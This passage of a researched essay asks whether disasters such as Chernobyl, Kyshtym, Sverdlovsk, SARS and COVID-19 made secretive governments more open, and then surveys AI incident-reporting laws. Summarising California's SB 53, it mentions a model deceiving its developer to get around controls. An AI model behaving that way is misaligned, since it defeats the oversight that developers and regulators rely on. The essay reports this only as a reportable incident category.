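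But an offer in a speech commits a government to little. In *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, a study of the Soviet side of the negotiations, Hotta (2021) found that Soviet diplomacy changed little after the January announcement. On 14 May, the White House complained that Moscow had not yet agreed even to a meeting of experts on nuclear testing (Reagan Library, 1986).

The Soviet concession at Stockholm in August came seven months after the offer, and Chernobyl happened about midway between the two. The accident may have helped turn a vague promise into a concrete one.

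### What Soviet leaders said about nuclear war

Soviet radio was linking the accident to arms control in its foreign broadcasts by 29 April, a day after the first public notice. Gorbachev made the same link on television on 14 May. He said the accident "showed again what an abyss will open if nuclear war befalls mankind", as translated in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*. He added that the world's nuclear arsenals held thousands of catastrophes far worse than Chernobyl.

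But in that speech Gorbachev said the accident had strengthened the leaders' belief in the foreign policy the party congress had adopted in February. He did not claim to have changed his mind, and he did not mention arms inspections.

Two weeks later, on 28 May, Gorbachev was blunter. He told a closed meeting of Soviet diplomats that Chernobyl was a tragedy, but that they had to turn people's alarm against war, "to the benefit of our policy". If peaceful nuclear power carried such risks, he asked, what could one say about nuclear weapons? The National Security Archive has the Russian text. Gorbachev was plainly looking for political advantage, although he may also have meant what he said.

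In another part of the speech, Gorbachev told the diplomats to seek compromises and to stop being so stubborn that foreigners called them "Mister Nyet". This instruction matters more for inspection than his remarks about the accident do, and he gave reasons for it other than the accident. He wanted to spend no more on defence than the country needed, and he thought Washington was trying to exhaust the Soviet Union in an arms race.

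Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant, Anatoly Chernyaev, noted that Gorbachev told the Politburo on 5 June that after one or two more such accidents "we would get it worse than from a total nuclear war". Savranskaya takes this as a sign that Gorbachev was thinking about the link between Chernobyl and nuclear weapons, but the context suggests he was talking about reactors. In the notes, published as Chernyaev (1986), in *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*, he was demanding that officials never let such an accident happen again, and he went straight on to the cost.

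At the Politburo session of 3 July, Gorbachev called the accident "close to the use of a weapon of mass destruction", a comparison the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, also made. Gorbachev argued for telling the world the truth as well. According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), he said: "Whatever is not a specifically military issue should not be kept secret."

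That sentence counts against the view that Chernobyl opened Soviet bases to inspectors. Less than two months before the concession at Stockholm, Gorbachev was urging openness because of the accident, but he left the armed forces out of that appeal.

There is better evidence that the accident affected how Gorbachev thought about nuclear war. Zubok quotes a new argument that Gorbachev tried out on Richard Nixon, who visited Moscow that summer. Gorbachev said a weak country could explode all its nuclear weapons on its own soil, which would be suicide for that country but "a slow killing" for its enemy. This was easier to imagine after fallout from one reactor in Ukraine had reached Sweden.

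Shevardnadze later wrote that Chernobyl had convinced Soviet leaders that morality and politics could not diverge. In his 2006 essay, Gorbachev wrote that the accident had opened his eyes "like nothing else", and that a single SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, could contain a hundred Chernobyls. But he rejected the theory that the cost of the clean-up had stopped the arms race, pointing to his plan of January 1986, which came before the accident.

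Gorbachev already feared nuclear weapons, and Chernobyl probably made that fear more vivid. He told an interviewer in 1994 that when he took charge of the arsenal he knew about the report on "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill the earth. He also described an exercise in which he refused to order a retaliatory strike "even for training purposes".

### The test moratorium

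The accident had its clearest effect on nuclear testing. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but it refused. On 24 March 1986, a month before the accident, he told a small group of colleagues that the Americans were forcing him to end the moratorium. According to notes published by the Gorbachev Foundation, the leaders had decided to announce its end, but they would not resume tests at once and would return to the moratorium if the United States stopped testing.

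At the time of the accident, the moratorium was coming to an end. In his speech of 14 May, Gorbachev extended it to 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and explicitly linked the decision to the attention people were now paying to nuclear questions. Resuming nuclear tests while Europeans were still throwing away contaminated milk would have been embarrassing.

In the announcement, Gorbachev also offered to meet Reagan in a European capital or in Hiroshima to agree on a test ban, but he had first proposed a summit on testing on 29 March. American officials dismissed the speech as propaganda for a domestic audience, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials View Speech as Propaganda*.

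In August Gorbachev extended the moratorium again, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported. This extension may have been harder to get approved. According to an American analysis in the Reagan Library, he went on television to assure people that the country would remain safe, and the Central Committee summoned senior media and ideology officials the next day. The analysts took this as evidence that the decision was controversial.

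Zubok cites another historian, Matthew Evangelista, who credits the international disarmament movement with the idea of the moratorium and especially with its continuation. Chernobyl could still have played a role, because the accident gave that movement a powerful new argument, as Gorbachev knew.

However, a country can stop testing without letting a single foreigner in.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

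On 28 May, the day Gorbachev spoke to his diplomats, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. It called for three monitoring stations around each country's main nuclear test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the aim was to show that verification problems need not prevent a test ban. The scientists also hoped to improve estimates of the size of nuclear tests, which an existing treaty limited to 150 kilotons.

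An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Seismometers in other countries can detect large explosions, but they may miss small ones or mistake them for earthquakes. Instruments close to the site can detect much weaker signals.

The Americans quickly raised $1 million from foundations, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), and in early July a team installed about a dozen devices in the hills near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) described this as the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. That month, the scientists took their first recordings to a conference in Moscow that included a session with Gorbachev. The recordings showed earthquakes but no nuclear tests. Soviet scientists expected to be in Nevada by November to set up their own equipment, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets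 to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy, was the most direct personal link between this project and Chernobyl. He represented the Academy in the agreement, according to a Russian history of the project (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), and he organised the Moscow conference. He was also helping to direct the clean-up at Chernobyl. A visitor who heard him speak that year told Peace Magazine that Velikhov had said the accident affected him profoundly and deepened his commitment to disarmament.

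"Deepened" seems the right word, because Velikhov had joined Gorbachev's inner group of advisers after the Geneva summit of November 1985. The agreement was signed 32 days after the explosion, so it had probably been under discussion beforehand.

Chernobyl may still have helped indirectly by prolonging the moratorium. If the Soviet Union had resumed testing in the spring, its generals would have had more secrets to protect and a much stronger reason to keep American instruments away. The American visitors were scientists rather than government inspectors, and they had no access to weapons. Even so, the Soviet government had let them record what happened at one of its most secret sites, because it wanted to show that a test ban could work.

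### Who decided to accept inspection at Stockholm?

Historians disagree about what happened next. Zubok writes that Chernobyl "forced" Gorbachev's hand on nuclear weapons. By his account, Gorbachev decided to seek a breakthrough in arms control immediately after the accident, and the success at Stockholm was the first result.

Hotta denies that Chernobyl was the decisive impetus and gives most of the credit to Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky. Shevardnadze became foreign minister in July 1985 with no diplomatic experience. He listened to his subordinates and gave negotiators more freedom, which allowed Grinevsky to push for a deal from below while Gorbachev supported it from above. Together they overcame opposition from the KGB and the military.

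Hotta has the better case. Zubok writes mainly about nuclear weapons, gives Stockholm only a couple of sentences and relies on the order of events. He doesn't quote anyone in the leadership who gave the accident as a reason for admitting inspectors. Hotta studied the negotiation itself, and the new foreign minister and his way of working were in place nine months before the reactor exploded.

Akhromeyev's behaviour also supports Hotta, because neither his knowledge of the disaster nor his own January plan had made him want foreign inspectors. He had reported to the Politburo's Chernobyl group on the army's work at the site, so few Soviet officers knew more about the accident. Yet Zubok records that he and other commanders tried to resist on-site inspection until the political leadership overruled them. In late August Akhromeyev went to Stockholm and announced the concession himself.

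Soviet generals were not unusual in this. Lundin writes that the military establishments of several countries strongly resisted inspection at Stockholm.

Chernobyl could have contributed in two plausible ways without being decisive. One is that, after hiding an accident, the Soviet government had more need to let others check its promises. In early May The Christian Science Monitor's *Chernobyl and diplomacy. Soviet nuclear accident raises questions about arms policy* asked whether Moscow's handling of the accident cast doubt on its trustworthiness in arms control. Gorbachev was aware of the problem, because on 14 May he accused Western governments of using Chernobyl to argue that agreements with the Soviet Union were impossible.

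The accident also gave Gorbachev reason to distrust officials who told him to leave secret matters to them. On 3 July Dolgikh complained of the "super-secretiveness" of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons as well as reactors. Sokolov admitted that an inspection had found bad radiation conditions on submarines and poor storage of nuclear warheads. Hearing this might have made Gorbachev readier to overrule the General Staff in August, but the notes of the 3 July session do not mention Stockholm, so this remains a guess.

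### The statement of 29 September

Three days after the IAEA's special session on nuclear accidents ended, the Soviet government publicly linked the Vienna conventions with the Stockholm accords. The IAEA's *Statement Issued by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1986) says that these agreements disprove the common view that "no agreements on security issues are possible". It also says that a new approach to "trust and openness" between states has "again triumphed" in Vienna, and calls for an end to nuclear testing.

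The statement is good evidence of how Moscow wanted others to see its policy. In May Gorbachev had complained that the West was using Chernobyl to show that nobody could do business with him. In September his government presented two sets of agreements as proof that other countries could work with it.

The joint announcement of the Vienna and Stockholm agreements is weak evidence that the accident led to the Stockholm concession, since governments often announce successes together and these two came within days of each other. The Vienna treaties also gave foreigners no right to inspect Soviet reactors, even though an accident at one had prompted the treaties. The Stockholm agreement let foreigners inspect Soviet troops, who had nothing to do with the accident. If Chernobyl had made Moscow willing to accept inspectors in general, Soviet power stations would have been the natural place to start.

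### From Stockholm to the missile treaty

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev told Reagan that he would go as far on verification as needed to remove American doubts. The summit collapsed over Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, but the two sides agreed on the missile treaty the following year.

Moscow had strong reasons of its own to want that treaty. American Pershing missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within minutes. In the summer of 1986 a group of Soviet military experts proposed giving up the Soviet SS-20s in exchange for the Pershings' removal, and Gorbachev supported the idea. He also feared the expense of competing, and before Reykjavik he warned his colleagues that the country would lose a new arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". The Reagan administration would not sign without strict verification, so Moscow had to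 accept inspectors to get the treaty. Washington became more cautious about unlimited inspections in 1987, once it seemed that Soviet officials might visit American factories.

Gorbachev was also becoming less worried about what inspectors might discover. Chernyaev, in his 1986 diary (published by the National Security Archive), credited Gorbachev with realising that "nobody is going to attack us even if we disarm totally". If he believed this, he had less reason to fear foreigners counting Soviet missiles. Zubok thinks Gorbachev's meetings with Western leaders, including Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, helped him lose his old fears of the West. Chernobyl had shown him how dangerous nuclear material was, but it gave him no reason to think NATO was harmless.

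Zubok writes that the Stockholm inspections were later essential to carrying out the missile treaty, so any influence Chernobyl had at Stockholm would have carried over to the treaty. But the army's resistance to Gorbachev's arms policy broke only after a different embarrassment. On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a young West German amateur pilot, flew a small plane from Finland to Moscow and landed beside the Kremlin. Gorbachev used the humiliation to replace the defence minister, and more than 150 officers lost their posts and faced trial. Six months later Gorbachev signed the missile treaty, which let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases.

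## Have other disasters made secretive governments more open?

Other disasters have seldom made secretive governments more open, and usually not for long. The Soviet government hid the 1957 Kyshtym explosion for almost 32 years, and it never admitted that a military laboratory had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. China became more open five months into the SARS epidemic of 2003, but it has withheld data on the origin of COVID-19 since 2020. Both epidemics led to stricter international health rules, whereas the Three Mile Island accident, which happened in an open country, led to no treaty.

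### Kyshtym, 1957

The explosion at the Mayak complex on 29 September 1957 is the closest thing to a control for Chernobyl, because the same secretive ministry was responsible for both sites' reactors and fuel. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) reports that the cooling of a waste tank failed unnoticed. The waste heated to 350°C and blew off a 160-ton concrete cover. Local newspapers speculated that the strange colours in the sky were polar lights. With no official explanation, officials made farmers slaughter their animals and bury their crops, then emptied and demolished more than 20 villages with over 11,000 inhabitants.

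In May 1958 the CIA heard from Soviet visitors to the Brussels world's fair that there had been an accidental atomic explosion, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. The agency kept this secret until November 1977, when an American citizens' group obtained 14 documents and the agency withheld another 15. Rabl writes that the CIA had a clear picture by 1960 but stayed silent to protect the image of the American nuclear industry. This probably overstates what the CIA knew, because the visitors had dated the explosion to the spring of 1958 and the released papers did not establish whether a nuclear plant or a waste store had blown up.

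Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biochemist, wrote in 1976 that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals. American officials had a reason to doubt his account, since their own weapons plants also stored liquid waste in tanks. When American visitors asked about the explosion in the Soviet Union, their hosts said they knew nothing and dealt only with peaceful power stations, according to a 1978 memo from the US nuclear regulator included in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. The US Energy Department's waste specialists believed that there had been a nuclear accident, but not that waste could explode.

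A quarter of a century after the explosion, American government scientists were still arguing about whether it had happened. Soran and Stillman (1982) rejected Medvedev's account in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They agreed that land east of Kyshtym was contaminated but blamed years of careless dumping, leaky reactors and acid fumes. They did allow that ammonium nitrate might have exploded in a dried-up waste pond, which was close to the real chemistry.

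Moscow admitted the 1957 accident on 16 June 1989. A deputy minister said a tank had exploded, and TASS said the accident had stayed secret because it happened at a military plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. TASS put the release at 2 million curies, compared with 50 million for Chernobyl, and said nobody had died. Rabl puts the release at 20 million curies. The Soviet figure is lower mainly because it covers only the cloud, not what fell close to the tank.

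The Soviet admission of the 1957 Kyshtym accident came in a TASS report on a debate in the city of Chelyabinsk about a proposed nuclear power station, according to Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant*. After Chernobyl, officials had to argue with local people about new reactors, and in the Urals that meant answering questions about the old accident. Moscow gave the IAEA a report the following month, according to ATOMICA (1998), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia. Kyshtym therefore did nothing to make the Soviet state more open, and it was glasnost, with some help from Chernobyl, that led the state to disclose the accident.

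### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In the spring of 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Workers at a military plant had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The government blamed contaminated meat. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

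Reports reached the émigré press within months, and in March 1980 the United States publicly asked Moscow for an explanation. But American officials could not prove their suspicions. The spores had not crossed a border, and anthrax from infected livestock was a plausible explanation. Moscow also had more to lose than it did over Chernobyl. It had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, so an honest account would have meant admitting that it was breaking a treaty.

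Sverdlovsk suggests that Chernobyl did not teach the Soviet leaders to be honest about accidents in general. In September 1986, the month when governments adopted the nuclear accident treaties in Vienna, Soviet officials repeated at a conference on the biological weapons treaty in Geneva that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. In 1988 Pyotr Burgasov, a Soviet medical official, took autopsy records and photographs to the United States. According to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*, he persuaded many Western scientists, although the victims' swollen lungs suggested that they had inhaled the spores. Hoffman (2010), introducing a set of internal Soviet documents, writes that the top leaders debated the cover-up of the germ weapons programme in the last years of the Cold War and rebuffed American and British protests.

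Boris Yeltsin, the party leader in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, when he was president of Russia. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and he could blame a government he had helped to bring down.

Scientists soon confirmed what he had said. Russian and American researchers spent two years interviewing survivors and had access to public health records, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. They reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther out along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

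The rules changed little. The Geneva conference of 1986 asked governments to tell each other about unusual outbreaks of disease, but did not make this a legal duty. Talks on adding inspections to the biological weapons treaty collapsed in 2001.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

A few days before the Sverdlovsk outbreak, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. A local radio station broadcast the news about four and a half hours after the accident began, while Soviet radio took almost 67 hours to report the Chernobyl accident.

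After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the plant company's first statements were too reassuring, and officials contradicted one another for days. About 140,000 people left the area. But journalists could question everyone involved, and a presidential commission published a critical report seven months later. The American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body that December.

Even an open country may not know how serious its own accident was. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, nobody knew how badly the core was damaged until engineers lowered a camera into the reactor in 1982. They later found that about half the core had melted.

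Foreign governments asked for reports, and some sent observers, but no treaty followed. Very little radioactive material had escaped, and none of it threatened another country. American regulators could also fix most of the faults themselves. The accident did draw attention to emergency planning, which helped produce the IAEA guidelines that diplomats worked from in 1986.

### SARS, 2003

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. Provincial officials knew about it by January 2003 but treated their findings as secret. In February, after rumours reached the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, the officials reported 305 cases and five deaths and said the outbreak was under control.

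Later that month a sick doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests caught the disease and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Foreign hospitals were now treating a disease that Beijing said it had contained, so other countries had their own evidence of the outbreak, as they had from air filters after Chernobyl.

On 3 April the Chinese health minister said that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew this was false and wrote to two television channels, which did not use his letter. On 8 April *Time* magazine published his statement that one military hospital alone had 60 patients, seven of whom had died. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's official count from 37 to 339, dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor, and began publishing daily figures.

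Hu Jintao had become party leader only the previous November, so he could blame others and present the change as a break with bad habits. Gorbachev had been in a similar position, but the results in China were more modest. China built an online system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to the national authorities. It also adopted national rules on open government information in 2007, although officials had begun drafting them before SARS. The press stayed under party control, and in 2004 the authorities detained Jiang for several weeks after he wrote another letter, about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

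The international consequences were greater. China had not broken any specific duty to report SARS, because the International Health Regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members had agreed in 1995 to revise the regulations, but the work had moved slowly. After SARS they finished the revision in two years, and the new regulations took effect in 2007.

The regulations avoid two weaknesses of the 1986 Notification Convention. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, whereas the convention sets no deadline more specific than "forthwith". WHO may also act on reports from other sources, ask the government to verify them, and share what it knows with other countries if the government refuses to cooperate. The convention gives the IAEA no such powers. But neither WHO nor the IAEA can send investigators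 into a country without its consent.

### Was COVID-19 China's Chernobyl?

The Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan tested the revised regulations. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice on the city health commission's website about a cluster of pneumonia cases, which the Chinese government had not reported to WHO. WHO asked for verification the next day and received details of 44 cases on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had already sequenced the virus, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a Shanghai scientist allowed an Australian colleague to post it without official approval. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

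That was much faster than in 2003, but slow for a virus that spread so easily. The regulations helped WHO ask questions but could not make anyone in Wuhan answer them fully.

Li Wenliang, a Wuhan eye doctor, had warned colleagues about the disease in a private chat group on 30 December. The police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. When he died of COVID-19 on 7 February, many people posted angry messages on Chinese social media, and a hashtag demanding freedom of speech spread widely before censors removed it. Commentators in several countries asked whether this was "China's Chernobyl". The comparison was familiar in China too, because a popular television drama about the Soviet accident had come out the year before.

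The comparison was reasonable. Local officials had hidden bad news from their superiors, a professional had told the truth and suffered for it, and the public had found out. But many of these predictions depended on the government failing to control the virus, and by April it had largely succeeded, using very harsh lockdowns. Meanwhile hospitals in Italy and New York were overwhelmed. Chinese state media pointed to this worse disaster in the West every day, whereas Soviet citizens in 1986 had no such example to point to.

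Xi Jinping also had no policy of openness that the pandemic could speed up. He had been tightening control of the press and the internet since 2012. He replaced the party leaders of Wuhan and its province, as Gorbachev had punished the managers of Chernobyl. His government later declared Li a martyr, but it jailed Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who had filmed in Wuhan during the lockdown.

The best argument for the prediction came almost three years later, in November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities protested against the lockdowns. Some held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors, and a few called on Xi to resign. The government abandoned its "zero-COVID" policy within two weeks, perhaps because of the protests, but it did not become more open. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths for the wave that followed, while outside researchers estimated that one to two million people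 had died.

### The missing data on the virus's origin

Chinese officials have been most secretive about how the pandemic began. When an international team visited Wuhan in early 2021, they gave it summaries instead of the raw data it wanted on 174 early patients. That July they rejected a second round of work that would have included audits of laboratories. In early 2023 Chinese scientists uploaded genetic data from swabs taken at a Wuhan market three years earlier, then withdrew the data after foreign researchers noticed it. The swabs showed that raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, had been in stalls where the virus was found, but not that the animals were infected.

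In June 2025 WHO's advisory group reported that most of the available evidence on the origin of Covid-19 favoured natural spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, full details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or safety records from the city's laboratories. The Chinese government says that it has shared more than any other country and that investigators should look in other countries, including the United States.

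The secrecy does not prove that a laboratory was to blame. Soviet officials hid the size of the Chernobyl release and Chinese officials hid SARS patients, and much of this was habit. But the dispute has made openness riskier for Beijing. American politicians have demanded compensation, and in 2020 China put heavy duties on Australian barley soon after Australia called for an independent inquiry. In contrast, once the Soviet government had admitted an accident at Chernobyl, the source of the radioactive cloud was beyond dispute, so Moscow gained little from further denial.

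### The health rules after COVID-19

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments add a highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. They do not let WHO investigate an outbreak in a country without its government's permission. The United States and a few other countries rejected the amendments, and the United States left WHO in January 2026.

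The World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, adopted a separate, legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It is not yet in force because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies make from them. Poorer countries do not want to hand over samples and then be among the last to get vaccines, as many were in 2021.

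Negotiators missed the annex's May 2026 deadline and now aim to have it ready for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen "with pandemic potential" and what a country must do when it detects one, Ramakrishnan reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Some delegates told him there was no reason to rush, but one of the agreement's architects took the opposite view in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

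Almost seven years after the outbreak, the main new treaty on pandemics is unfinished, whereas the Notification Convention was in force six months after Chernobyl. This is partly because the nuclear treaty required much less. A government can send a warning with almost no sacrifice, while the pandemic annex divides up valuable medicines.

### The cases side by side

| | Chernobyl | Kyshtym | Sverdlovsk | Three Mile Island | SARS | COVID-19 |
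|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside detection | Yes, in two days | Rumours and secret intelligence | Rumours within months | Not needed | Yes, through patients abroad | Yes, within weeks |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Disputed until 1989 | Disputed until the 1990s | Yes | Yes | Place clear, cause disputed |
| Harm across borders | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, worldwide |
| Existing institution | IAEA | IAEA, two months old | None with inspectors | IAEA | WHO | WHO |
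| Ready draft text | Yes, guidelines | No | No | No | Partly, a revision under way | Regulations, but no draft treaty |
| Leader who gains from openness | Yes, within limits | No | Not until Yeltsin | Already an open state | Briefly | No |
| Government's admission | Three days; fuller account in four months | 32 years | 13 years | Same day | Five months | Weeks; origin data still missing |
| New international rules | Two treaties in five months | None | Voluntary reports | Voluntary guidelines | Binding rules in two years | Amended rules; treaty unfinished |

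Binding international rules followed only the three disasters that harmed other countries, which makes sense because governments rarely negotiate about damage confined to another country. Negotiations seem to go faster when a draft already exists. Diplomats had a full draft in 1986 and most of one in 2003, but they had to write the pandemic agreement from scratch.

Detection by foreigners probably forces a government to admit that something has happened, but it does much less to make the government explain why. Foreigners detected Chernobyl, SARS and COVID-19, but only Gorbachev and, for a while, Hu Jintao saw an advantage in telling their own people more.

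### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon offered a way to explain such differences. He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Officials notice some problems and ignore others. Specialists work on proposals, often for years and without any particular crisis in mind. Politics changes as leaders, public moods and pressure groups come and go. A major reform becomes possible when all three line up, which Kingdon called a policy window. People he called policy entrepreneurs must then connect a proposal to the problem before attention moves on.

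The treaties of 1986 fit this pattern well. Fallout made the problem impossible to ignore, the IAEA already had guidelines, and Gorbachev wanted to look cooperative just when Western governments wanted to calm their voters. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, was the obvious person to push for the treaties. After Three Mile Island, there was an opportunity for reform in Washington but hardly anywhere else. After COVID-19, everybody recognised the problem, but governments disagreed about the remedy, and relations between China and the United States were worsening.

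Kingdon developed his theory from interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, where journalists and legislators can push a problem onto the agenda. In a closed state, leaders can hide a problem from the public, as Soviet leaders did after Kyshtym. The theory is also easy to apply in hindsight, because one can always say that the window was open if a reform happened.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper on lessons for AI from past crises. They examined the 2008 financial crisis, a 2017 computer virus attack and COVID-19, and found that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones. They call COVID-19 a cautionary tale and blame its contested origin, distrust of experts, and the WHO's lack of enforcement powers.

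The contested origin is a convincing reason, but the lack of enforcement powers is less convincing, because the IAEA had none in 1986 either. Wilkinson and colleagues also expect the best results from crises that hurt all the major powers equally. That fits the financial crisis, but not Chernobyl, which hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States and still produced two treaties, or COVID-19, which hurt everyone.

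### What six cases can prove

The six cases in the table provide very little evidence on their own, because six conditions that are each either present or absent have 64 possible combinations. Several conditions also tend to occur together. For example, a disaster that crosses borders is more likely to be detected abroad, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters.

The entry for leaders is the least reliable. Part of historians' evidence that Gorbachev gained from openness is that he chose it. Somebody filling in the table in May 1986, when he had been silent for two weeks, might well have written "no".

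The cases are also not independent of one another. Three Mile Island helped produce the guidelines that made the 1986 treaties quick to write, Chernobyl helped bring out the truth about Kyshtym, and the rules written after SARS shaped the response to COVID-19. Governments also make agreements without any disaster, as when they banned military bases in Antarctica in 1959, so a list of disasters cannot show that a disaster is necessary for agreement.

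The most serious gap in this table is disasters that outsiders have never heard of. The 1975 Banqiao dam collapse killed tens of thousands of people, and China kept the death toll a state secret until 2005. This table omits any disaster that is still secret, just as a table made in 1975 would have omitted Kyshtym. The share of disasters that make a secretive government more open is therefore probably lower than these six cases suggest.

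## Who must be told about a serious AI accident today?

Developers of the most powerful AI models must report some serious accidents to regulators in California and the European Union, and a similar rule takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. China's deadlines are much shorter but cover cybersecurity incidents in general. No treaty specifically obliges a government to warn others about a dangerous AI failure. Most of the American and European rules apply only after somebody has been harmed, and their deadlines start when the company finds out about the accident.

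### What the laws require

| Law | What must be reported | Deadline | Who reports to whom | Are foreign governments told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Provider to the authority of the EU country where it happened | The authority tells the European Commission; no duty to tell countries outside the EU |
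| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general models) | The same kinds of harm | "Without undue delay" | Provider to the EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No duty outside the EU |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent cases, to the police or another suitable authority | No |
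| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Damage to networks, systems or data above a set size | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Operator to its regulator and the police, or to the provincial internet authority | No |

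Article 73 has little practical effect yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice accept reporting deadlines of between 2 and 15 days, depending on the incident. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers someone needs to run the model. Article 55 also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe,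 so EU officials could learn of an American or Chinese company's accident even if that company's own government said nothing.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It covers four kinds of incident, and the first three require actual harm. The first is tampering with or stealing a model's weights, if this leads to death or injury. The second is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public cannot request the reports, but the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary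 every year from 2027.

China's measures took effect in November 2025. An incident qualifies if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan. Provincial officials must pass a major incident on to Beijing within an hour. A similar deadline would have helped Gorbachev after Chernobyl, when he had to ask his colleagues why they first heard of the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. The Chinese measures probably don't cover an AI system that gives patients dangerous advice without damaging any network or data.

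### Does any government have to warn another?

In the European Union, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident reported under Article 73. A separate cybersecurity law requires them, where appropriate, to tell other affected member states about a significant incident. These rules come closest to a binding duty between governments, and neither extends beyond the EU.

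The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, commits its parties to exchange information "as appropriate" on AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no deadline and does not define an accident.

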